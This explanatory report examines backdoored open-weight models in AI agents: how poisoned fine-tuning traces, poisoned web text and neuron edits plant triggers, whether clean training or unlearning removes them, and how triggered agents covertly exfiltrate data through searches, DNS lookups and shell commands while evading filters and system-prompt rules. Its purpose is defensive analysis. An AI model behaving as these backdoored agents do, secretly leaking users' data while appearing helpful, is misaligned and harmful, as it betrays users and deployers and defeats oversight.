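# Treating third-party model weights as untrusted code in AI agent deployments

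## Why downloaded model weights resemble untrusted code

Treating third-party model weights as untrusted code means that an organisation takes the same security precautions with a downloaded AI model as it would with a program from a stranger. Researchers at Microsoft divide a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses those numbers to turn input into output. Many models can share the same code, and the differences in their behaviour come mostly from the weights, which are learned in training. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

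The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Such a model usually comes without its training data or training code, so the person who downloads it has little record of how it was trained. The checkpoint is often not the original developer's. People also download fine-tunes (models that someone has trained further on extra data), compressed copies and merges of several models, as *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes. Any of these may come from a publisher the downloader cannot check.

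A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool, such as a web search or a shell command, and supplies its arguments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly as working "with little to no human oversight". The amount of oversight varies, but a bad tool call can do damage because often nobody checks it before it takes effect.

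A model's context is everything it can read while it works. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents into two groups. Some belong to the current task: the user's prompt, the conversation so far, and the record of earlier steps and tool results. Others persist from one task to the next, such as stored memories of the user, records from a document collection and the list of installed tools. The model can copy anything in its context into its output, including the arguments of a tool call.

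A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular trigger occurs. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The trigger can be ordinary language. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built triggers from common professional vocabulary, such as a question that mentions both "caregiver" and "support". Triggers can also come from sources other than the user. Zeng and colleagues also consider triggers that appear partway through a task, such as the name of a production server in a tool's output.

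### One request through an agent

A hypothetical company gives its analysts a research assistant. The model is a fine-tune from a public hub, and nobody at the company can vouch for its publisher. It runs on the company's own servers and has session memory, a search over private documents and a web search. The analysts' questions produce about 2,000 outbound queries a day. The private documents include customer profiles and, in an old setup note, a 256-bit access key to another company system. Zhang and Pei describe the combination of session memory and unrestricted outbound connections as common among agents built on open-weight models.

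An analyst asks an AI agent which customers a new import rule will affect. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles the context from standing instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, anything relevant from session memory, and the analyst's question. The serving program then runs the weights on this context to generate text. In this case, the text contains the name of the document search tool and a query for customers who import the goods the rule covers.

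So far nothing has happened outside the model. Next, a parser, which is ordinary software, looks for tool calls in the output. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the widely used serving program vLLM, gives an example. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the parser extracts a function name and two arguments (the place and the unit of temperature), and the application looks up the function of that name and runs it. In vLLM's automatic mode, the model generates text without constraints and the parser extracts what calls it can, so the arguments may be malformed. The documentation explicitly makes the application responsible for handling the calls.

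The harness runs the document search under the assistant's account, and the search returns whatever that account may read. The harness appends the results to the context, which now contains the customer profiles as well as the analyst's question. Then it runs the model again. This time the model outputs a web search for the text of the import rule, and the harness sends the query over the internet and appends the results. The loop continues until the model produces a reply with no tool call, which the harness sends to the analyst.

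Two features of this loop matter for security. In normal operation, private material and an outbound request pass through the same context a few seconds apart. The harness also uses its own permissions to act on text that the weights produced. The hosting company Together AI warns developers in *function calling and tool use* that "a tool request is not authorization" and recommends human confirmation before anything irreversible. Plenty of software is less strict. *AgentTune* (2026), which presents a toolkit for training agents, describes a built-in shell tool that passes a model-generated string directly to the operating system's command interpreter. It advises treating any deployment that exposes this tool to an untrusted prompt as offering remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run commands on the machine. The same reasoning applies to untrusted weights, since they also help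 determine the string.

### What weights have in common with code

The idea that a model may be a program is older than language-model agents, and it once had a narrower meaning. The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, warns that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The warning is literal because a TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the library executes. Those operations are powerful enough that anyone loading an untrusted graph should assume it can run arbitrary code. Other model formats have had a related weakness, in which just opening the file can start a hidden program.

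Safer formats, of which safetensors is the best known, deal with that problem by storing only numbers. A model in this format can still act maliciously when it runs, although many deployers have concluded that it is safe. To refute that conclusion, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the security company JFrog, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to steal a secret, as described in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. On the first turn of a conversation, if a shell tool was available, the model emitted one command that read the secret from its environment and sent it out. It then answered the user's question as usual. The file contained no executable code, so it was safe to load, and a scanner for malicious files would not detect the attack.

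In this newer sense, weights resemble code because whoever chose them can influence which commands run on the deployer's machines, under the deployer's accounts. Zeng and colleagues, who advise auditing weights as one would code, write, "Whoever controls the weights therefore controls the agent". That is slightly too strong, because a harness can refuse a call, and they add that the agent's permissions limit the damage. Within those permissions, the planted behaviour can be as small as a command of a few words that downloads a longer program and runs it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned training data or a poisoned checkpoint can likewise lead to remote code execution in coding agents.

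Weights are harder to inspect than code because they have no human-readable source. A reviewer who is suspicious of a program can look for the line that opens a network connection and check why it is there, and even without the source an expert can take the compiled program apart. Banerjee, who works on AI policy, points out that developers of ordinary software write its behaviour down explicitly, whereas an AI system learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who poisons the data may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model". Statistical tests of weights exist, but they produce evidence with error rates rather than a readable account of what the model does.

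Trying out a model is a weaker check than it seems. The JFrog model showed no malicious behavior when the harness offered no shell tool, so someone who evaluated it in a chat window, as people commonly do with a new download, would have seen only a helpful assistant. A clean test shows how a model behaves under the conditions tested, and attackers choose triggers that those conditions are unlikely to include.

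Checking file hashes does not rule out a backdoor either. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the hash. If the research assistant's weights match the hash that the publisher posted, the company knows that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the hash. Banerjee recommends repeating the check during deployment, because an intruder might swap the weights for poisoned ones. These checks are worth doing, but the hash will still match if the publisher planted a backdoor or built the fine-tune on a checkpoint that already contained one.

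### Where the comparison breaks down

Once started, an ordinary malicious program can open files and connections itself, within the limits the operating system sets. Weights in a numbers-only format can only take part in a calculation that produces text, and that text has no effect until other software acts on it. Zeng and colleagues note that the output planted by their own attack has to match the format the harness parses, and that ordinary prose, "which no parser accepts as an action, does nothing". Formats differ between harnesses, so an attacker has to guess the right one or cover several.

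Haryati and Zychlinski tested the dependence by running the same weights in five tool-call formats under nine conditions each, changing only the deployer's setup. When they offered the model no tools, it made no call in any format. In a container with no network, it issued its command every time, but the command failed, so the secret did not leak.

Everything the model outputs passes through software that the deployer chose. The deployer decides which tools exist, which account each one uses, what that account may read, where requests may go, and which requests need a person's approval. The deployer can set these limits without knowing whether the weights are clean.

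The advantage shrinks as the tools become more general. A model with a shell can write and run programs, which nearly eliminates the difference between untrusted weights and an untrusted program. For the research assistant, with its three fairly narrow tools, the difference is still large. It is also easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave, including the final answer. Among earlier leaks from chat products, Haryati and Zychlinski cite one that occurred through the display of images in the chat window. When a chat window automatically loads an image from an address in the model's reply, the address itself can carry data out without a tool call.

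Instructions do not reliably stop a backdoored model from running commands. Haryati and Zychlinski wrote four system prompts that told their backdoored model not to run commands on its own initiative, and tested each prompt in five formats. The backdoor fired in all 20 trials. Any rule that must hold even when the weights are malicious has to be enforced by software that the weights cannot override.

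### Two neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is a more familiar danger to agents than a backdoor, and the effects of the two can look the same from outside. In a prompt injection, the model is clean but reads hostile text. For example, a web page might contain a hidden sentence telling the research assistant to put customer names into its next search. The defender can look for such sentences and try to filter them out before they enter the context. With a backdoor, there may be no hostile text to find. An analyst asks an innocent question that happens to contain the trigger, and the instruction to leak is already in the weights. Replacing the model with a trustworthy one removes the backdoor, but how exposed the assistant is to hostile web pages then depends on the new model.

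A malicious tool is a third route to the same loss. Jia and colleagues write that for the attack to work, the agent must select the tool, the agent must pass its context along as arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. Their attack achieves the first two with a tool name and description worded to mislead a clean model. A defender can inspect such a tool or refuse to install it, but backdoored weights can cause the loss without one. The research assistant's web search could be legitimate software from a reputable supplier, working as intended, and the model could still leak its context in the words of the query.

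Whether those words reach the attacker depends on the tool. A tool that queries a single search company sends them to that company, but one that fetches any address, or sends requests to an outside documentation service, can deliver them to a server the attacker owns. Zhang and Pei assume such a server, disguised as a legitimate source of information. Their attack also mixes the categories, because the server's replies contain subtle cues that steer the backdoored model towards drawing more details out of the user.

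### Why self-hosting does not keep data in

Companies often run open-weight models on their own machines for privacy, which avoids the risk of sending every prompt to a hosted model's provider. The research assistant sends customer profiles and analysts' questions to a server in the company's own building, and using the weights does not in itself send any data to their publisher.

The model runs locally, but its tool calls still send 2,000 queries a day out of the network, and the model writes those queries. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, or 43 characters in the encoding commonly used for web addresses, so it fits easily in one query, which would be 0.05% of the day's queries. Zhang and Pei assume local deployment, in which the victim downloads a specialised fine-tune, runs it at home or at work, and connects it to memory and search. They consider centrally hosted services with strict lists of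 permitted connections less exposed.

A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, is only as effective as its network rules. Haryati and Zychlinski put their model behind a gateway that dropped all outbound traffic except DNS lookups, which turn website names into numerical addresses. The secret still got out inside the lookups in five of the six formats they tried. In 1973, Butler Lampson named the general difficulty the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass that data on. Disconnecting the research assistant from the internet would stop these leaks, but it would also end the web search, which is half of what the analysts use it for.

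## How backdoors get into weights and whether further training removes them

The publisher of a backdoored checkpoint may have planted the backdoor or may not know about it. Developers train a language model in stages, and different people can tamper with each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions or operate tools. An attacker can poison the data for either stage by adding examples that teach the planted behaviour, or can directly edit the weights in the finished file.

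### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A model learns to work as an agent from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an earlier agent saw and did. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly fine-tune a cheaper model on traces of a strong "teacher" model attempting the tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces to find out how many it takes to plant a backdoor.

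The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent is a customer service assistant that looks up accounts and changes orders through tool calls, and in WebArena, it completes tasks on websites. Each poisoned trace contained harmless-looking text as the trigger, followed by a tool call that sent the user's details or goal to an outside server.

In the τ-Bench experiment, the training data contained 4,000 clean samples plus the poisoned ones. The attack success rate (the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs) was 0% with 40 poisoned samples, 1% with 80 and 97% with 100. Filtering out most of the poisoned samples does not help if the attacker started with several times the number needed. On WebArena, the attack needed 225 poisoned samples among 45,000 to have any effect, and 454 to reach a 99% success rate.

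These counts are specific to the models and triggers tested. With 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) leaked data in 47% of triggered tasks, while three larger versions did so in more than 99%. The trigger's wording also mattered. In the web tests, with 5% of the data poisoned, natural-sounding text worked 98% of the time and a string of random identifiers only 8%. An attacker therefore has little reason to use strange strings that a reviewer might notice.

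The poisoned models completed as many ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data, and their benchmark scores were well above the original model's. A developer who checked only those scores would have concluded that the fine-tuning had succeeded.

Anyone who supplies traces can mount this attack, including a data vendor or a contributor to a public dataset. So can anyone who controls a web page or tool that the teacher model uses. Boisvert and colleagues hid an instruction to leak data in a tool's output and in web pages. The teacher followed it, and the resulting traces went into the student model's training set. Training raised the rate at which the student followed the same hidden instruction from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena. The trigger in this case was the injected instruction itself, so the training made the model much more likely to follow one particular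 prompt injection.

Off-the-shelf safety filters missed much of the poisoned data. The best of four flagged 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web traces. That left more than 370, and 225 had been enough for some effect. On τ-Bench, the strictest filter caught 21% of the poisoned samples and also flagged half of the harmless ones.

A publisher who fine-tunes a model can plant a backdoor most easily, because nobody else needs to see the training data. The hypothetical company's research assistant runs on this kind of model. The model's publisher could have poisoned the training set on purpose, or bought traces that someone else had poisoned.

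### Poisoned web text

Many more people can add to pretraining data, because anyone can publish a web page. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an outsider with no other access could make a future agent run a command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model to work as a command-line agent, using only clean data. The planted command downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it, so the attacker could change the script at any time after deployment.

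For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Staff at a targeted company would type such paths in ordinary work, so the attacker would not need to access the machine or plant anything for the agent to read. The backdoor also fired on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. When the trigger was instead a row of rare characters that the attacker had to insert into the agent's context, the success rate was 10.5%.

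Both figures use a looser criterion for attack success than the ones from τ-Bench. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The chance on a single attempt could be much lower. If every prompt were equally susceptible, about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure.

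Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that mentioned the rule as if it were a fact about how a system works. The prose was far more effective, at 92.7% against 3.2% for the imitated conversations. One explanation Hu and colleagues offer is that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but does not correct a false belief that the model can later act on. The prose is also harder to filter out of training data, because it has no distinctive format to search for.

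By the paper's document counts, 0.1% of the corpus is roughly half a million short documents, which is a lot for an attacker to get into a web crawl. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, though, and the rate was, oddly, lower (0.8%) with twenty times as many. Earlier research on simpler behaviours found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus. If that also holds for agents' commands, an attacker would not need proportionally more text to poison a larger corpus.

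Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to pretrain one to test this. The poisoned models scored the same as clean ones on general benchmarks and never produced the planted command on ordinary command-line prompts.

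An honest publisher can still release a model with this kind of backdoor. But the attacker has less control than someone who poisons a fine-tune. They must choose the trigger and the server address before training, then hope that the documents get past the filters and that the address still works when the model reaches its target.

### Editing the finished weights

Someone who can write to the checkpoint file can insert a backdoor without a training run. Lazarus, a method that Zeng and colleagues developed at Microsoft, does this by changing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that reacts to some pattern in the text so far and, when active, makes certain next tokens more likely. A large model has thousands in every layer. Some are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on normal input. In two of the models they examined,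 Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 neurons in the last layer with almost no effect.

Dormant neurons are useful to an attacker because the model's normal behavior doesn't depend on them. An edited neuron stays inactive on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears, it activates and pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. The next edited neuron supplies the next token, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The rest of the file is unchanged.

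In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, the team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. When they used 23 example sessions to fit the edit, the planted command appeared in 98.8% of triggered test cases. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor. Editing six neurons made the command appear in 51% of triggered cases with 23 examples and in 83.7% with about 2,400. The command never appeared in the test cases without a trigger.

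These figures measure prediction in recorded sessions, not the behavior of agents running freely. The researchers checked whether the model would predict each token of the command, given the correct tokens before it. The command was harmless and printed a short message. It must also match the victim's harness. When Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit to Qwen3.6-27B to cover many formats, it succeeded in 26% and 75% of cases with two harnesses from the training data and in 40% with one that was not in that data.

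The edited Qwen model solved 37 of 88 command-line tasks on a standard benchmark, while the original solved 41. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A deployer who had only the edited copy would have nothing to compare it with.

The people who could do this include anyone who republishes a model in compressed or merged form, an intruder who takes over a publisher's account, and an employee of the developer with write access to the weights. They need little computing power, and AI tools are lowering the skill required. The core idea came from an AI coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. However, the edit leaves unusual patterns in the weights, which a scanner can look for.

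### Does training on clean data remove a backdoor?

Many deployers fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data anyway. This might also remove a backdoor, because neural networks tend to lose behaviours that further training does not reinforce. But a clean dataset contains no examples of the trigger, so it does not directly train the model to ignore it.

In the best-known early test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors, one of which inserted vulnerabilities into code, and then put them through standard safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding the model when its attempts produce good results) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately.

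Boisvert and colleagues found much the same with agents. They fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean examples, after malicious traces had made up half of the τ-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% with up to 5,000 clean samples. The WebArena test gave the defender a better chance, because the clean data was the original training set with every poisoned sample removed, but the rate stayed at 100%. Ordinary task success improved at first, so the models were learning from the clean data, but they did not learn to stop leaking information.

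More recent results are less discouraging. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the planted action was to upload a file of credentials. The backdoor fired every time in the released models. Clean fine-tuning cut that rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks then left the rates about the same. This is unsurprising, since the reward depended on fixing the bug, and a backdoor that never fires during training doesn't lower the reward.

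To see why the outcome can vary so much, consider a single small step of clean training. Let $L$ be the backdoor's loss, a number that is low when the trigger reliably brings out the planted action. Zhan and colleagues approximate the effect of the step as

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} - \eta \, (G_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Each $G$ is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, for the backdoor and for the clean data respectively. Training moves the weights against $G_{\text{clean}}$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the backdoor's loss goes up and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and little happens. If they point the same way, clean training actually reinforces the backdoor. The approximation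 holds only for one small step, but it fits what the researchers saw. The product was negative in all three models whose backdoors faded.

How firmly the attacker planted the backdoor also matters. Among variants that differed mainly in this respect, backdoors still succeeded 23% to 95% of the time after the same clean fine-tuning. This may partly explain why Boisvert and colleagues saw so little forgetting, but the two teams also used different tasks, triggers and amounts of training, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

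An attacker can plan for the deployer's training. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before release to make the backdoor last, without using any of the deployer's data. The table gives the attack success rates after the deployer's clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
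|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered trials, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. Adding the backdoor also cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop that anyone who compared it with the original would notice. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another method designed to make a backdoor survive several rounds of clean fine-tuning that the attacker cannot predict, including rounds on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming.

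Even the good results leave considerable risk. If the trigger came up in 20 of the research assistant's 2,000 daily queries, a backdoor that fired every time would leak 140 times a week. One that fired 7% of the time would still leak about ten times a week, and a single leak is enough to expose the access key.

Fine-tuning on clean data can activate backdoors planted during pretraining. Hu and colleagues saw little sign of their backdoors in the raw pretrained models, which had not yet learned the format for issuing commands. Clean fine-tuning taught the 4-billion-parameter model that format, and its file-path backdoor then fired at a rate of 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after a round of safety training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A company could therefore test a base model, find no backdoor, and then activate one by fine-tuning the model for its own agent.

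### Unlearning a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If the deployer knew the trigger, they could remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model on many examples in which the trigger appears and the model responds normally. Without that knowledge, they can install a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the hidden backdoor.

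In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The hidden triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The planted actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Because a real defender would not know the hidden trigger or action, the known backdoor always used different ones.

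They ran 115 experiments, and in 15 the known backdoor failed to install. In the other 100, merely installing it had the following effects on the hidden one:

- In 56 cases it was erased. The planted action now occurred in fewer than 5% of triggered trials.
- In 19 cases it was rerouted. The original action had all but gone, but the model still recognised the trigger at least half the time.
- In 15 cases it persisted, with the original action still occurring in at least half of triggered trials.
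- The remaining 10 cases fell somewhere in between.

In 8 of the 19 cases, the hidden trigger was rerouted, so that it set off the known backdoor's action at least half the time. This need not do any damage, because a defender can choose a harmless action for the known backdoor. But it does mean that the model can still detect the attacker's trigger when it no longer performs the attacker's action.

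Huang and colleagues then unlearned the known backdoor, which removed almost all of the remaining hidden ones. When they trained the model to ignore the known trigger and continue with the task, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead trained it to point out the trigger and decline the planted action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Most of those runs started from hidden backdoors that installing the known one had already weakened, so they provide less evidence about backdoors that resisted that step. One treated model behaved normally on the hidden trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognizing it.

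A defender who installs a known backdoor for each plausible type of trigger might not remove an attacker's hidden one. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the hidden backdoor never persisted when its trigger and the new backdoor's trigger were of the same type, for example both cities. But they had trained the models to announce each trigger with a set phrase, so that they could measure recognition, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. They think this shared phrase allowed the new backdoor to replace the old one. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, and without it the hidden backdoor might persist.

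Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four, installing an additional, known backdoor erased only 36% of the planted ones, but then unlearning the known backdoor cleared 19 of the 21 cases tested. Even when a defender knew one of the original triggers, unlearning that backdoor did not guarantee a complete cleanup. It removed 52 of 60 other planted backdoors, and in one case a backdoor that sent money when the request was in French still fired every time.

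These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters in one test environment. More importantly, the researchers did not build their backdoors to resist the treatment. In a small follow-up, they replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using example traces from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing the known backdoor now erased four of the five. If a change that wasn't meant as a defence or an attack can make this much difference, an attacker who searches for durable versions will probably find some. An obvious next step would be to test the treatment on the strengthened backdoors of Zhan and colleagues.

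*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to unlearn one backdoor often suppressed several others. The experiments used six text models from three families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had eight backdoors that did things like switch the output to French or put it in capital letters. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors, so the suppression came from the unlearning rather than ordinary forgetting. The effect was strongest between backdoors whose removal changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

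Two of the backdoors were an exception. They made the model output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and mostly survived when the other kinds were unlearned. This is worrying for agents because the planted commands in the pretraining and Lazarus experiments are also fixed strings. Huang and colleagues did remove backdoors that performed specific actions through tool calls, so the exception may not apply to agents, but it would be unsafe to assume so. The eight triggers were also similar, each a sequence of three unusual words, whereas an attacker's trigger may look nothing like the defender's.

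*BackFlush* (2026) describes another method that adds known material to a suspect model and then unlearns it. The simplest form of unlearning removed the backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies its owner. Keeping the watermark required a gentler form. The method first compares the suspect model with a clean one to decide whether it needs treatment, but a deployer with an unfamiliar fine-tune may not have a clean model.

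It is also unclear whether unlearning would remove a Lazarus edit, because the backdoors used by Huang and colleagues and by Bouger and colleagues came from training. Another option is to delete ("prune") dormant neurons and then fine-tune the model. Zeng and colleagues call this the closest existing defence to their attack, since the neurons they edit are natural candidates for deletion. They add that this does not show that any given pruning rule would remove the command.

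The treatment is not very expensive for a deployer who can fine-tune a model. Huang and colleagues ran each round of training on a single high-end graphics processor, and the better of their two unlearning methods lowered ordinary task success by about four percentage points. Confirming that the treatment worked is harder. The researchers could measure the hidden backdoor's success rate because they had planted it themselves. A deployer can confirm that the known backdoor is gone, but can't test for the hidden one without knowing its trigger.

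## How a triggered agent leaks data through ordinary tool calls

A deployer cannot confirm that a hidden backdoor is gone, so it helps to know what one does when triggered. The most fully described leak is Zhang and Pei's Back-Reveal attack. When a question contains the trigger, the model looks up what the agent has stored about the user and sends it out inside a request that resembles a search. It then answers the question properly. The model uses only tools that the deployer has given it, so the attack does not break into anything.

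### From a question to a leak

The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary terms from a particular field, which can appear anywhere in the user's question. Zhang and Pei designed triggers for people who stream video, people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. An attacker would advertise the model as a specialist assistant for one of these groups. Members of that group would supply the trigger themselves when they asked for help.

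In one example, a user says that a parent is starting donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, and asks what to watch for. The model calls the session memory tool, and the harness returns the user's name, email address and city. The model then requests two calls at once, which modern tool-calling interfaces allow. One searches the web for the drug's side effects, and the other fetches a URL on the attacker's server. The URL looks like a query to a documentation site, but one of its parameters contains the user's details, encoded as a string of letters and digits. The harness runs both calls and returns the results, and the model writes a helpful answer about the drug.

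The string is not encrypted, so anyone who notices it can decode it. But it is easy to miss because it is short (a name, an email address and a city come to about 110 characters), and agent interfaces often shorten web addresses or show only a summary of what a tool did. Permission prompts don't help much either, because a user who approves a search tool usually approves the whole tool without seeing the addresses it will contact.

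Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, using invented user data in a sandbox. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the session memory and then sent a request to the attacker's server. They asked 1,000 triggered questions for each combination of model, field and trigger length, and the attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. Longer triggers worked slightly better and fired less often by accident. On 5,000 general questions, triggers of two or more words fired at most 0.3% of the time, compared with up to 1.2% for single words.

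The general questions came from a public dataset unrelated to the three fields, so the low accidental rate mostly applies to people the attacker isn't targeting. Caregivers routinely use words like "memory" and "care", and almost every question that contains both would cause a leak.

The backdoors hardly changed ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's conversation out of ten, each backdoored model scored 0.07 points (0.9%) below the original. Few evaluators would notice, since the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.03 to 0.06 points.

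### Why filters on retrieved content miss the leak

Agents that search for information often filter the results before the model reads them. A reranker scores each result for relevance and keeps the best few, while a prompt-injection filter looks for instructions aimed at the model. Zhang and Pei tested eight rerankers and two off-the-shelf filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and none of them stopped the attack.

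The main reason is that these defences inspect what comes back from a search, whereas Back-Reveal sends the data out in the request. The attacker's server already has the user's details when it replies, so even a filter that blocked every reply would not prevent that first leak.

A filter can still limit further leaks, because the attacker uses the replies to extract more data. A reply might state that network performance varies by internet provider and region, which the backdoored model takes as a cue to ask for the user's provider and region. Zhang and Pei measured how often three kinds of reply reached the model. A reply counted as reaching it if the reranker placed it in the top five results and any filter let it through.

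| Reply from the attacker's server | Reranker alone | With NeMo Guardrails | With LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Relevant information and an open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Relevant information and a factual-sounding hint | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters did reasonably well against open requests, which they were designed to catch, but a hint contains no instruction for them to detect. Zhang and Pei used default settings and placed the filters only on retrieved text, so a filter that read the whole prompt or the model's final answer might do better. It would still have to inspect the outgoing request to stop the first leak.

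### How much a longer conversation gives away

The attacker's replies can also keep the backdoor active. They contain more trigger words, which the model repeats in its answer, and that answer becomes part of the context for the next turn. In one of Zhang and Pei's examples, the user replies with a city and an internet provider. These details also leak, even though the user's message contains no trigger, because the model's previous answer contains one.

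Zhang and Pei did not measure how much a whole conversation would leak. They estimated it from the single-turn results for an invented user with a ten-field profile, assuming that each successful turn yields two new fields. Let $a$ be the rate at which the trigger works (0.97), $d$ the share of the attacker's replies that reach the model, and $c$ the probability that the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the context. The chance that a turn succeeds is $p = c \times a \times d$, and their formula for the number of fields leaked after five turns is

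$$\text{fields leaked} \approx \min\left(2\sum_{t=1}^{5} p^{t},\; 10\right)$$

The reported number of fields is about 7.8 for a fully cooperative user ($c = 1$), 5.2 at $c = 0.75$, 2.6 at $c = 0.5$ and 0.8 at $c = 0.25$.

However, the formula does not produce these numbers. With the paper's own values for $a$ and $d$, it gives between 5 and 6.5 fields for the cooperative user and about 1.4 at $c = 0.5$. Part of the discrepancy may come from the term $p^t$, the chance that every turn so far has succeeded, because it ends the attack at the first failure. If later turns could still succeed, the cooperative user would lose about 8 fields, close to the reported figure. The estimates are best read as rough upper limits, as Zhang and Pei recommend, since real users change the subject or decline to answer.

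User cooperation matters most when the agent starts with little information. The research assistant can already reach customer profiles and an access key, so an attacker would not need to persuade an analyst to reveal anything.

### Triggers that do not depend on the user

A topic trigger works only if somebody raises the topic. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) instead used the date, which a harness may write into the model's standing instructions. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a shell tool and routine software tasks. If the stated year was before 2026, the model did only what the user asked, so anyone testing it in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong. If the year was 2026, the model also issued a second command, which uploaded the machine's environment variables to the attacker's cloud storage. Environment variables are settings that programs read when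 they start, and they often include passwords and access keys.

The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, averaged over 21 settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. With an earlier date, the hidden command fired in 0.7% of cases, with a peak of 2.2% at one setting. The held-out test set had only 100 requests, so small differences between these rates mean little.

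This model had weaknesses that a careful buyer might have spotted. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. It also lost 12 points on a test of common sense and 6 on a test of general knowledge. But its accuracy on command-line tasks rose from 45% to 88%, which is what someone looking for a coding agent would care about.

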